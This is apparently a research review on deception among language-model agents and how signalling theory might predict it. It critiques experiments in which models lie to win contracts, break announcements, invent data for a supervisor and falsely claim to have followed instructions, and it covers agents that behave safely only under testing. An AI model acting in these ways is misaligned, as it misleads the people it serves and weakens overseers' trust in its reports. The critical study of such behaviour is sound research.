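Most of the evidence so far comes from animals, bacteria, robots and simple programs. Unlike these, an agent built on a language model starts with a language and habits from its training, and it can work out what it would gain from a lie before telling it. Several groups have tested how such agents behave when lying benefits them, and one claims to have shown that deception becomes evolutionarily stable.

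### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs $3,500 and 21 days, and the other needs $6,500 and 10 days, so neither can truthfully promise to meet both limits. The client sees only what the bidders write. An auditor, which also knows the bidders' real costs and abilities, counts their false claims. GPT-4o played both client and auditor. Human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner 96 per cent of the time.

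Six models from 2025 acted as bidders. After a session, a bidder learned whether it had won, reflected on why, and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows the results when the original instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception. Deception density is the share of a bidder's turns that contain a false claim.

| Bidder | Win rate before | Win rate after | Deception density before | Deception density after |
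|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Density also rose for all six models when their instructions permitted deception.

A smaller experiment used ten scenarios and three of the models, all with permission to deceive. Some bidders revised their instructions without guidance. Others first read advice to deceive and win at all costs, or advice not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. Bidders advised not to lie did well. Among them, Gemini won every contract with a density of about 0.40, compared with 0.82 without guidance. Kimi won 90 per cent of its contracts with the advice to deceive.

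Ying and colleagues then tested strategies that bidders had developed in one scenario on nine new ones. Bidders that had not revised their instructions won between 11 and 22 per cent of the new contracts. Deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won all of them, while honesty-guided Qwen won 67 per cent. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is a general skill, whereas honesty has to be adapted to each case.

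The honesty-guided bidders still lied. Gemini and Kimi made more than five distinct false claims per session after being advised not to lie, compared with about 3.7 without guidance, though they made them in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as the rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The transfer test therefore compared two styles of lying, and bidders using either style easily beat the unrevised bidders.

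### Problems with the win rates

The client was instructed to name one of the two bidders as the winner, so their win rates should add up to 1. But in the single-bid contests used for the "before" figures, the reported rates for the two bidding positions add up to at most 0.16 for any model. The appendices don't explain what happened in the other contests. The client may have rejected both bidders, or the bidders may have faced opponents that the tables leave out.

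When two bidders debated over several rounds, their win rates did add up to 1. Each session in the published self-revision procedure also has five rounds. If the "after" figures come from sessions of that length, the change in format alone could have raised the average win rate to about one-half, and GPT-5's 0.48 would then be no better than chance.

The density figures have a similar problem. When a bidder makes only one bid per session, the share of turns with a false claim should equal the share of sessions with one. For GPT-5, the paper reports 0.64 for turns and 0.94 for sessions.

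The models that increased their lying most did not gain the most from it either. DeepSeek had the largest rise in density of lies and the smallest rise in win rate. The experiment is reasonable evidence that bidders in a contest like this one revise their instructions towards more falsehood, but much weaker evidence that the extra falsehood won them the contracts.

### Was deception evolutionarily stable?

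Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy in this contest. By the standard definition, a population of deceivers would have to resist any rare alternative, including honesty. If a client always chooses one of two bidders, two equally skilled deceivers each win half the time, so deception resists honesty if an honest bidder wins less than half of its contests against deceivers. Nobody measured that win rate. The bidders that had revised their instructions competed against bidders that had not but also lied in most sessions, and no honest bidder entered a population of deceivers.

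The experiment also had no evolving population. Each bidder revised its instructions once, and no procedure copied the successful versions or removed the others. Deception was already common before any revision, when bidders without permission to deceive made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of single-bid sessions. So the experiment could show deception increasing, but it could hardly show it emerging.

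The client was especially easy to deceive because its instructions were to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements and whether the bidder sounded professional and reliable. The client could not check a promise or learn from a bad choice. It was a fixed receiver, like the program described earlier that grants any well-formed request.

In this contest, all six signalling views predict widespread lying.

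| View | Why it predicts widespread lying here |
|---|---|
| Costs keep signals honest | Making a claim costs a bidder almost nothing. |
| The cost of lying keeps signals honest | No bidder loses anything when a claim is false. |
| Lying and trust settle into a mixture | The client cannot become less trusting as lies become more common. |
| Deception benefits the deceiver only while it is rare | The client does not remember earlier bids. |
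| Shared interests keep signals honest | A bidder wants the contract whether or not it can do the job. |
| Receivers keep senders honest | The client cannot verify claims, punish a liar or avoid it next time. |

The increase in falsehood is therefore consistent with the theory but doesn't favour any one view. It also provides little evidence about what would happen if clients could adapt, which several of the views disagree about.

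### Changing what a lie is worth

An experiment can test the theory more directly by changing the benefit of lying while keeping the rest of the situation much the same. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) did this with eight language models. In each trial, a model privately chose one of two acts and then wrote a message to another player. The other player then chose its own act. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it named the act the model had not chosen, regardless of the model's intentions.

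The basic game was matching pennies, in which one player can win only if the other loses. Taylor and Bergen compared it with the stag hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating, and with a game in which every outcome was worth zero. In another version of matching pennies, the other player chose before the model sent its message, so a lie could not affect the result. A final version added a reminder that lying is morally wrong. The table gives the number of deceptive trials out of 144.

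| Model | Matching pennies | Stag hunt | All outcomes worth zero | Other player has already chosen | Moral reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 7 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 31 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 41 | 34 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
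| Llama 3 70b | 71 | 61 | 32 | 25 | 58 |

Across the eight models, 19 per cent of messages in matching pennies were deceptive. The share fell to 6 per cent when nothing was at stake and 4 per cent when the other player had already chosen. Five models lied significantly more in the basic game than in either variant. The theory predicts this pattern, because a false signal spreads only if it changes the receiver's behaviour to the sender's benefit.

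Common interest had a weaker effect. The deception rate in the stag hunt was still 15 per cent overall, and only Claude Opus lied significantly less there than in matching pennies. In 164 stag hunt trials, a model said it would choose the cooperative act and then took the safe one, while in only 8 did it do the reverse. One would expect this from a player that wants its partner to take a risk it avoids itself.

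The models also lied less than selection would probably favour. In matching pennies, a player has to stay unpredictable, so its messages should carry no information about its choice. If each message named one of the two acts independently of the player's real choice, half the messages would be false. Only Llama 3 came close, at 49 per cent. Claude Opus's messages were false 22 per cent of the time, so an opponent that believed them would have won most of the time, unless many of the other messages named no act.

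The moral reminder changed none of the payoffs, yet GPT-4 Turbo's lies fell from 23 to 0. Llama 3's fell only from 71 to 58. Signalling theory doesn't predict such an effect or explain why it varies so much between models.

### Announcements that agents break

When a game is played only once, the other player can't respond to a lie later. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play the same game for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then chose an action. After the round, all the agents saw who had done what they announced and gave one another trust scores, which they could read before the next round. Neither making an announcement nor breaking it directly reduced an agent's payoff.

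The experiment tested three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick) in six games. When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke from 0 to 98.6 per cent of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Lying did not always decline with repetition.

| Model and game | Announcements broken at first | Announcements broken later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, sharing a restaurant bill | 100% | 6% in the second round, then 12–28% |
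| GPT, sharing a restaurant bill | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| GPT and Claude, contributing to a shared pool | 97–100% | 1–10% towards the end |
| Llama, contributing to a shared pool | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| GPT, waiting for someone to volunteer | 10% | 33–38% |

If receivers keep senders honest, agents should lie less when they interact repeatedly and can identify one another. GPT and Claude fit this prediction in the shared-pool game, but Llama does not. All three faced the same payoffs, so payoffs alone did not determine how much these agents lied. Ten rounds may be too few for Llama to adapt, or Llama may not connect a loss of trust with its own announcements.

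Some of the broken announcements weren't deceptive in the functional sense. In the restaurant game, diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal but all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. Llama agents usually announced an expensive meal and ordered a cheap one. They broke 98 per cent of their announcements, yet earned 2.99 each per round, compared with 2.00 for GPT agents, which all ordered expensive meals.

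Less lying didn't always mean more cooperation either. When GPT and Claude agents played the restaurant game together, at first about nine in ten announced a cheap meal and then ordered an expensive one. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced expensive meals. Their average trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but they kept ordering expensive meals and earning 2.00 each. They lost nothing by telling the truth once no agent's order depended on what the others announced.

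A single Llama agent did badly in a group with four GPT agents or four Claude agents. It tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced cheap ones, while they ordered expensive meals whatever it announced. It earned 0.82 per round to the GPT agents' 2.37, and 0.02 to the Claude agents' 2.62. These gaps persisted through all ten rounds. An evolving population would quickly lose an agent whose trust put it at such a large disadvantage, but here the agent stayed in the game however much it lost.

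### A supervisor that loses trust

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a longer relationship in *LH-Deception*, where one agent worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up while another supervised it. The supervisor gave feedback and recorded how much it trusted the worker over time. A separate auditor later read the whole exchange and marked deceptive answers. The worker was put under pressure by unexpected events, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrived within two weeks.

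The auditor marked 21 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's answers as deceptive and 79 per cent of DeepSeek V3's, the lowest and highest shares among the 11 models tested. Most of the deception was made-up information. Models that deceived more earned less trust, and DeepSeek V3's average trust score was below −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1.

This suggests that a supervisor can notice something wrong over a long relationship, which it must be able to do if receivers are to keep senders honest. But the supervisor's satisfaction with the work fell along with its trust, so it may have been reacting to other flaws in the work of a model that invents data. Distrust also had few consequences. The supervisor could ask for another attempt, up to three per task, but could not replace the worker. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored repeated warnings about how to cite documents, then claimed to have absorbed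 the requirement while still citing them wrongly.

Xu and colleagues also tested two models under different levels of pressure. Deception rose as pressure increased from low to high, which would make sense if admitting failure has worse consequences under more pressure. But when pressure rose further, to the highest level, GPT-4o deceived less. It tended to respond with statements about being honest and reliable, which looks more like a trained reaction to alarming language than a response to incentives.

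### Training on what an audience prefers

None of these experiments selected among agents. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer by training models on messages that an audience had preferred. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated readers chose between them, and El and Zou then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. The models had instructions to remain truthful.

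The table shows how often a separate model detected falsehoods before and after one form of this training, in which the models also learned to predict the readers' comments.

| Falsehood | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
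| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as a 189 per cent rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, but more than 95 per cent of those posts still contained no detected disinformation. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell, so greater popularity did not always require more disinformation.

The readers saw only the messages, so they could not check them against the original product or news story. Like the client in the bidding contests, they did not learn from being misled. In one example, training led a model to claim that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A reader who wants a soft case would prefer that pitch whether or not it was true.

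This training is a form of selection because it strengthened whatever had led to the preferred message, even if the model had not planned it. But it selected between two messages from the same model, and the model went through the training examples only once. The results show which way a model moves at first when trained on audience approval, but not how far falsehood would spread over many rounds or what would happen if readers became more sceptical.

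### Selection among prompts

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, did select among agents. Each population contained 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered a difficult arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency, whether the answer was right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and another instead charged them 1 unit per token. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt. The same language model wrote the new agents' prompts by altering those of the five most profitable survivors.

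The agents had no information about the payment rules, no feedback and no memory. Even so, accuracy in the market with fines rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the market that charged for tokens, average use fell from 309 to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Selection can therefore change the behaviour of language-model agents even when no agent is trying to adapt.

A fee like the token charge could act as a signal cost because it directly affects which agents survive. Here the charge also selected against the reasoning steps that agents needed to reach a correct answer. A platform that charged by the token to discourage false requests could likewise end up with agents that checked their own claims less carefully.

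The experiment did not test signalling, because the agents never communicated with one another and the market bought every answer without having to act on it. The experiment also covered little evolutionary time. Each run had a population of 20 and replaced about 50 agents when the market charged for tokens, and fewer than 20 when it imposed fines. In the final round with token charges, the average agent still lost about 60 units, so the population was probably still changing.

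Pilgrim and colleagues included a comparison that removed agents at random, to measure the effect of rewriting alone. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent without any selection. The change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough to suggest that the model that rewrote the prompts tended to improve them. Without such a comparison, an experimenter could mistake the rewriting model's bias for the effect of selection.

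### How self-revision differs from selection

Ying and colleagues studied self-revision, in which an agent changes its own instructions after seeing a result, whereas signalling theory mostly describes selection.

Self-revision can change behaviour much faster than selection. In the compute game with a signal cost of 0.1, selection took about 29 generations to make liars half of all askers. If every asker saw that lying was advantageous and rewrote its instructions, they could all become liars after one round. Receivers can change just as quickly. In the repeated games, Claude agents went from breaking every announcement to breaking 6 per cent of them after seeing one result.

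Self-revision can also spread a behaviour that makes agents less successful. A bidder that loses a contract may decide that it should have exaggerated more, when it actually lost because its price was too high. Selection would remove agents that misjudged their losses this way often enough, provided that selection was stronger than the tendency to misjudge them.

The compute game shows how strong selection would have to be. Suppose that requests are free, holders grant them all, and liars face an expected penalty of 0.4. An asker that lies whenever it is not in need then does worse than an honest one by 0.7 × 0.075 = 0.0525 per meeting. Suppose also that a share μ of honest askers rewrite themselves as liars in each generation, and that no liars change back. If x is the share of liars, then

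dx/dt = μ(1 − x) − 0.0525x(1 − x)

and the share settles at μ/0.0525. If 1 per cent of honest askers become liars in each generation, about 19 per cent of askers will be liars in the long run, even though lying puts them at a disadvantage. If more than 5.25 per cent do so, everyone eventually lies.

A trained habit of honesty can instead limit lying or stop it from spreading. With a signal cost of 0.1 and no penalty, liars have an advantage of 0.1575 per meeting. If 5 per cent of them return to honesty in each generation, liars level off at about 68 per cent of askers. If more than 15.75 per cent do, lying can't spread. These calculations assume that holders never change. They show that a model's own tendencies can matter more than selection when the difference in payoff is small.

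Biologists usually assume that mutations arise regardless of whether they will be useful. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the evolution of agents Lamarckian instead, because an agent can pass on what it has learned to its descendants. If an agent records in its memory that holders believe a particular excuse, all its copies can start with that excuse. False information in the memory can spread in the same way, even if selection does not favour it at every step.

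The survey also argues that safety tests select for deception. Agents that always behave safely give up some performance, and tests remove agents that are openly unsafe, so agents that behave safely only during tests do best. This is a reasonable prediction from signalling theory, with the tester as the receiver. The survey treats it as confirmed by Anthropic's finding that models which learned to exploit flaws in one task also misbehaved in others. But that finding shows misbehaviour spreading across tasks within a model, not competing variants evolving to pass a test.

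### The case for applying the theory

The main reason to expect the theory to apply is that selection acts on the effects of agents' behavior, whether or not the agents planned them. The market experiment supports this because its agents adapted to payment rules they knew nothing about.

The agents' ability to plan may make the theory more useful in the short term. Taylor and Bergen's models had never undergone selection in those games, yet most of the models that often lied did so mainly when lying could help them. Agents that plan can respond to a new penalty as soon as they learn of it, whereas agents that can't plan adapt only through selection. Planning might also help populations reach equilibria that blind selection seldom finds. Agents that have never asked one another for help could agree on what a request means, without waiting for holders willing to grant one to arise by chance.

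### Reasons for doubt

The strongest evidence against applying the theory directly to language-model agents is that different models behave differently even when their payoffs are the same. In the shared-pool game, Llama agents went on breaking more than 80 per cent of their announcements, while GPT and Claude agents almost stopped. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a similar result from Vallinder and Hughes (2024), whose agents passed on strategies over ten generations of a game about giving. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. Selection might eventually remove such differences, but only if agents vary enough. If they all run on one model with the same trained habits, rewriting their prompts may never produce the most successful behaviour.

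It is also unclear how much these agents plan their lies. In the repeated games, more than 90 per cent of broken announcements in the most deceptive groups matched a private plan to say one thing and do another. But the experimenters had asked each agent to write down both what it would do and what it would say, which may have given it the idea that the two could differ. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used one-off games in which agents were assigned their announcements. Nine models broke 56.6 per cent of them on average, mostly without showing in their written reasoning that they knew they were breaking a promise. Since the agents had not chosen those announcements, breaking them is weak evidence of deception. A model may often just choose the action with the best payoff and ignore the announcement it was assigned.

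The theory is also harder to apply to agents that use language, because in the standard models a signal means whatever receivers have evolved to do in response to it. The Llama agent that lost money to its companions seems to have treated announcements as commitments, while the others did not. Different companies had trained these agents separately, and none had evolved in response to the others. A population that mixes such agents may begin far from any equilibrium, with some receivers that are very easy to deceive. The theory can still predict that selection will favour agents that exploit these receivers, but its predictions about stable levels of lying apply only after the receivers have had time to adapt.

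## What an experiment should vary and what each view predicts

The six views agree that an agent will lie if receivers always believe it and it loses nothing by lying. They disagree about what happens when that situation changes, so an experimenter can test them by changing one feature at a time. Before their experiment in Budapest, Számadó and colleagues listed which of their nine treatments should produce honest signals according to Zahavi, and which according to later game-theoretic models. The two lists differed on four treatments. The table below does the same for all six views and nine features of the compute game. Its entries and the experiment that follows are inferences from the models described so far, not published proposals.

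The symbol before each slash shows the predicted change in lying (the share of askers not in need that ask anyway), and the symbol after it shows the predicted change in trust (the share of requests that holders grant without checking). An equals sign means no lasting change. Requests start with a low signalling cost, and holders evolve in every row except the last, which compares evolving holders with fixed ones. The costly-signals column follows Zahavi's claim that honest senders must bear the cost themselves.

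| Change | Costly signals | Cost of lying | Mixture | Rare deception | Shared interests | Checking by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher signal cost | ↓ / ↑ | ↓ / ↑ | = / ↑ | = / ↑ | = / = | = / ↑ |
| Heavier penalty for lies | = / = | ↓ / ↑ | = / ↑ | = / ↑ | = / = | = / ↑ |
| More askers in need | = / = | = / = | ↑ / = | ↑ / = | ↓ / ↑ | ↑ / = |
| Liars gain more when believed | ↑ / ↓ | ↑ / ↓ | = / ↓ | = / ↓ | ↑ / ↓ | = / ↓ |
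| Larger share in the partner's reward | ↓ / ↑ | ↓ / ↑ | ↑ / ↑ | ↑ / ↑ | ↓ / ↑ | ↑ / ↑ |
| More expensive checks | = / = | = / = | = / = | = / = | = / = | ↑ / = |
| Repeated dealings with named askers | = / = | ↓ / ↑ | = / = | ↓ / ↑ | = / = | ↓ / ↑ |
| More deceivers at the start | = / ↓ | = / = | = / = | = / = | = / = | ↓ / ↓ |
| Holders evolve instead of always believing | ↓ / ↓ | ↓ / ↓ | ↓ / ↓ | ↓ / ↓ | ↓ / ↓ | ↓ / ↓ |

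Rows with opposite arrows are the most useful. For example, when more askers are in need, holders can tolerate more lies, so the mixture view predicts more lying. But askers and holders also agree more often about whether the holder should give, so the view based on shared interests predicts less lying.

In the row on starting populations, trust falls in the costly-signals column because many deceivers at the start can make holders so distrustful that nobody makes a costly request. If holders do the checking, the problem can instead be too few deceivers at the start, because checking may die out before it is needed.

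In the last row, the views predict the same direction of change but different end points. At a low signal cost, the mixture view predicts that 43 per cent of askers not in need will lie, and that holders that check should keep the figure near 11 per cent. The costly-signals view predicts that requests will lose their meaning and that agents will then stop asking.

### Charging every asker or only the liars

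If every request carries a charge, liars and honest askers both bear it, so the experiment cannot show whether the charge on liars or the charge on honest askers keeps requests honest. The experimenter decides which askers are in need, so the scoring procedure can charge liars and honest askers separately. The table lists four arms, and its net gains assume that the holder believes the request.

| Arm | Honest asker's net gain | Liar's net gain | Prediction if the liar's loss matters | Prediction if the honest asker's loss matters |
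|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge every asker 0.4 | 0.325 | −0.075 | Lying dies out | Lying dies out |
| Charge only liars 0.4 | 0.725 | −0.075 | Lying dies out | Lying spreads |
| Charge only honest askers 0.4 | 0.325 | 0.325 | Lying spreads | Lying dies out |
| Charge nobody | 0.725 | 0.325 | Lying spreads | Lying spreads |

The essential comparison is between the first two arms. Charging only honest askers would be an absurd policy, but it separates the views most sharply. A defender of Zahavi might reasonably reply that a handicap has to burden liars too, but would then be conceding that the liar's loss is what keeps signals honest.

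The design also fixes a weakness of the Budapest experiment, where the price gap between the two symbols was the same for high-quality senders across the condition-dependent treatments. Here the gap between asking and staying silent changes by 0.4 for an honest asker, more than half of what the asker gains from help.

The first version of this test should make holders grant every request. Liars should then fall from 10 per cent of askers to 1 per cent in about 46 generations, whether the platform charges everyone or only liars. Once holders can evolve, populations may fall silent more often when everyone is charged. A charge of 0.4 makes honest requests worthwhile only if trusting holders are common, whereas a free request is worth making as soon as a few holders respond. The results should report silence separately, because a count of false requests alone would make silent populations look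 honest.

### Raising the signal cost and the base rate together

The next test sets the signal cost at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 in separate populations with evolving holders. On the mixture view, lying should stay at 43 per cent for every cost between zero and 0.325, then fall to zero. Both views based on costs also put the threshold at 0.325, so trust distinguishes them from the mixture view better than the drop in lying does. The mixture view predicts that holders will believe a steadily rising share of requests, from 15 per cent at a cost of 0.05 to 92 per cent at 0.3. If only costs matter, holders should ignore requests below the threshold and believe them above it.

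Számadó and colleagues used two scores that suit this test. Their honesty score is the correlation between a sender's state and its signal, and their trust score is the correlation between the signal and the receiver's response. In the mixture, the honesty score would stay at about 0.53 as the cost rose from 0.1 to 0.3, while the trust score would rise from 0.39 to 0.91.

A gradual fall in lying as signal cost rises would fit neither account and would probably reflect imprecise copying. Suppose holders grant every request, and in each generation rewriting turns 2 per cent of liars into honest askers and 2 per cent of honest askers into liars. Liars would then settle at about 89, 82, 60 and 25 per cent of askers at signal costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. An experimenter could easily read this decline as evidence that each small increase in cost makes some askers honest.

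Varying the base rate of need at the same time gives a more demanding test of the mixture view.

| Signal cost | Base rate of need | Askers not in need that lie | Requests that holders grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 25% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 25% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 67% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 67% | 92% |

Changing the cost should affect only how much holders trust requests, while changing the base rate should affect only how much agents lie. Only one other view predicts this, the view that deception benefits the liar only while it is rare, and it does so when holders treat all requests as one signal. The two views' predictions differ only when liars can reword their claims. The predicted figures are averages over full cycles, so results from a short run could be far from these averages.

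### Raising the penalty and the price of checking separately

The effects of heavier penalties and less resource-intensive checks on lying should depend on who decides when to check. In the table, making a request uses no resources, and a liar that gets caught receives no compute and incurs the penalty.

| Who decides | Penalty | Price of a check to the holder | Askers not in need that lie | Requests checked |
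|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 0.325 | None | 43% | 30% |
| Platform | 1.3 | None | 0% | 30% |
| Holder | 0.325 | 0.04 | 29% | 50% |
| Holder | 1.3 | 0.04 | 29% | 20% |
| Holder | 0.325 | 0.01 | 5% | 50% |
| Holder | 1.3 | 0.01 | 5% | 20% |

When the platform checks a fixed 30 per cent of requests, the penalty determines whether lying leaves an asker better off. At the lower penalty, a liar still gains 0.13 if holders grant every unchecked request, so lying spreads until holders refuse some of them. When holders decide whether to check, the inspection game applies instead, and only the amount a holder gives up to make a check should change how often askers lie.

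The scoring procedure must calculate each agent's share in its partner's reward before deducting the liar's penalty, so that none of the penalty falls on the holder. Checks should also be perfectly accurate in every arm, so that reliability doesn't vary along with the cost of checking. The runs have to continue after lying first falls, because a heavier penalty will deter some liars immediately, and lying should recover only as holders respond by checking less.

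### Holders that learn and holders that cannot

At a signal cost of 0.1, nearly all askers should end up lying if holders always grant requests. If holders evolve, lying should average 43 per cent. At a cost of 0.4, it should make no difference whether holders evolve, because lying leaves askers worse off even when holders believe them. Testing both kinds of holder at both costs can therefore show how much of any honesty comes from the holders.

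The arm with fixed holders also reveals habits that come from training. If liars levelled off at 68 per cent there instead of spreading to the whole population, about 5 per cent of them would have to be switching back to honesty each generation for reasons unrelated to payoff.

An experimenter can also fix trust at intermediate levels. A lie loses 0.035 on average if holders grant 20 per cent of requests and gains 0.03 if they grant 40 per cent, so liars should decline in the first population and spread in the second. The turning point should be at 31 per cent. This tests the balance that the mixture view relies on without waiting for a population to reach it.

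### Shared rewards and repeated dealings

An experimenter can raise the holder's share in the asker's reward in one arm, and the asker's share in the holder's reward in another. The mixture view predicts more lying in the first arm and, if the increase is large enough, stable honest requests in the second. If shared interests promote honesty whichever side has them, lying should fall in both arms.

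An experiment can vary the conflict without changing the holder's stakes by adding a private bonus to the score of any asker that gets compute it does not need. A bonus of 0.1 raises the gain from a successful lie from 0.325 to 0.425. With a signal cost of 0.1, the mixture view predicts that holders will grant 24 per cent of requests instead of 31 and that askers will lie as often as before. Both cost-based views predict more lying if the bonus raises the gain above what a liar loses.

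To test repeated dealings, the experiment should give each relationship a fixed probability of ending after every meeting, so that agents never know which meeting is the last. If a holder discovers every lie and never forgives, honesty benefits an asker who expects at least 1.5 further meetings, or a 60 per cent chance of continuing after each one. The experiment should test chances on either side of this threshold, such as 40 and 80 per cent, which give about 0.7 and 4 further meetings. In half of the populations, the platform should give each asker a new name before every meeting. Longer relationships should reduce lying only where askers keep their names.

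### Prompts that give no hint

The market experiment of Pilgrim and colleagues is a good template because its payment rules appeared only in the scoring procedure. Every population descended from the same two-sentence prompt, which gave the agent's role and explained how to submit an answer. The model that rewrote the prompts was instructed to vary them, for example by adding or removing constraints, but was not told what the changes should achieve.

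For the compute game, an experimenter could keep separate populations of 20 askers and 20 holders. An asker would see blue if it was in need and yellow if it was not, then send a symbol or nothing. A holder would see the symbol or its absence and choose whether to transfer its block. The prompts would not contain the words "need", "request", "honest" or "lie". The experimenter could then use the same prompts in every arm that changes only charges, penalties, rewards or base rates. Arms with checking would need a further option for holders, and arms with repeated dealings would need a record of past meetings.

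Colours and symbols reduce the influence of a model's trained habits, but they remove the language that makes these agents interesting. A parallel version of the experiment should therefore let askers write "I need compute". *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) suggests that results from one version may not hold in the other. In four games with agents built on four models, structured messages changed the payoffs in most games, but without a predictable pattern. The symbols that agents chose were hard for people to interpret, so a single permitted symbol is safer than a free string of numbers.

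Another version would tell agents all the payoffs and let them plan. The description should state what each player gets for each colour, symbol and transfer, and give no advice. The bidding experiment of Ying and colleagues shows how easily a prompt can bias what agents do. In the standard instructions, they asked bidders to persuade the client and pointed out that the client would see only what the bidders said. Asking for private plans, as Shi and colleagues did, may also affect how much agents lie, so an experimenter could ask for them in a separate set of runs and compare the rates of lying.

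The experiment needs a separate control for rewriting, because a model that rewrites English prompts may add phrases such as "be accurate and honest" whether or not honesty benefits the agent. Pilgrim and colleagues measured such tendencies by removing and copying agents at random, and each version of this experiment should include the same comparison. The experimenter can then add the measured rate of rewriting to the equations before comparing their predictions with the results.

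### Confirming the payoffs that agents faced

The payoffs in an experiment may differ from those the experimenter intended. Ying and colleagues warned some bidders that "being caught will ruin your reputation", although no bidder in their arena had a reputation to lose. The warned bidders' behaviour therefore shows how they responded to the warning rather than to an actual loss of reputation.

The simplest check replaces the language models with scripted agents. At a signal cost of 0.1, with holders that grant every request, an honest asker should score 1.0675 per meeting and a liar 1.225. A holder that grants requests from honest askers should score 1.205, against 1.175 for one that always refuses. If the actual scores differ from these, there is an error in the scoring. Afterwards, the experimenter should recalculate every score from the raw record of states, messages and transfers, and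 confirm that agents with higher scores left more copies.

One arm should remove the conflict of interest. If an asker not in need loses only 0.1 by going without help, a successful lie leaves it 0.075 worse off even when sending the signal does not reduce its payoff, because it shares half of the holder's loss. Populations that start with honest requests should stay honest. If they do not, something other than a conflict of interest is producing the falsehoods.

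Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, show why these precautions matter. They tested language models on a game that Crawford and Sobel analysed in 1982. A sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a free message to a receiver, which then estimates the number. The receiver wants to be accurate, but the sender wants the estimate to be too high by b. At equilibrium, the sender can at best reveal which of several intervals contains the number. The maximum number of intervals falls as the conflict grows, from seven at b = 0.01 to two at b = 0.12.

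The models typically did something much simpler and reported the true number plus b, which a receiver can undo by subtracting b. Their messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Instructions to maximise payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. Some models stated the correct intervals when a prompt told them how many to use, so they could use that strategy but did not adopt it unprompted. A single round with informed agents may therefore reflect their trained habits more than their incentives, so the compute game needs selection over many generations.

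A measurement error also nearly led the study to the opposite conclusion. In the runs that gave models this hint, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval solution in 80 per cent of its messages at b = 0.01. The analysis program read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and mixed it with numbers between 0 and 1, so the messages appeared to contain little information. Nothing inside the program could have revealed the mistake. Hasani Balyani and colleagues added a direct count of correctly stated intervals, independent of the program's estimates. In the compute game, using a fixed symbol avoids most of this problem. For English messages, people should read a sample from every arm.

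In the Budapest treatments where both symbols cost the same, high-quality senders favoured one symbol in half of the groups and the other symbol in the rest. Averaged across groups, the results showed no honesty, even though local conventions had formed. An experiment should therefore score each population separately. The experimenter should fix each symbol's meaning using early generations and test it on later ones, because choosing the meaning after seeing all the data would find some convention even in random choices.

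### Invasion tests in both directions

An invasion test adds a few agents with a different strategy to an established population and records whether they spread. The experiment should test honest agents among liars as well as liars among honest agents, because honest agents may also spread, depending on how the holders have adapted. The table gives the newcomers' advantage per meeting.

| Setting | A few liars among honest askers, with holders that grant requests | A few honest askers among liars, once holders have adapted |
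|---|---|---|
| Signal cost 0.1 | Spread (+0.158) | Spread (+0.07) |
| Signal cost 0.4 | Die out (−0.053) | Spread (+0.28) |
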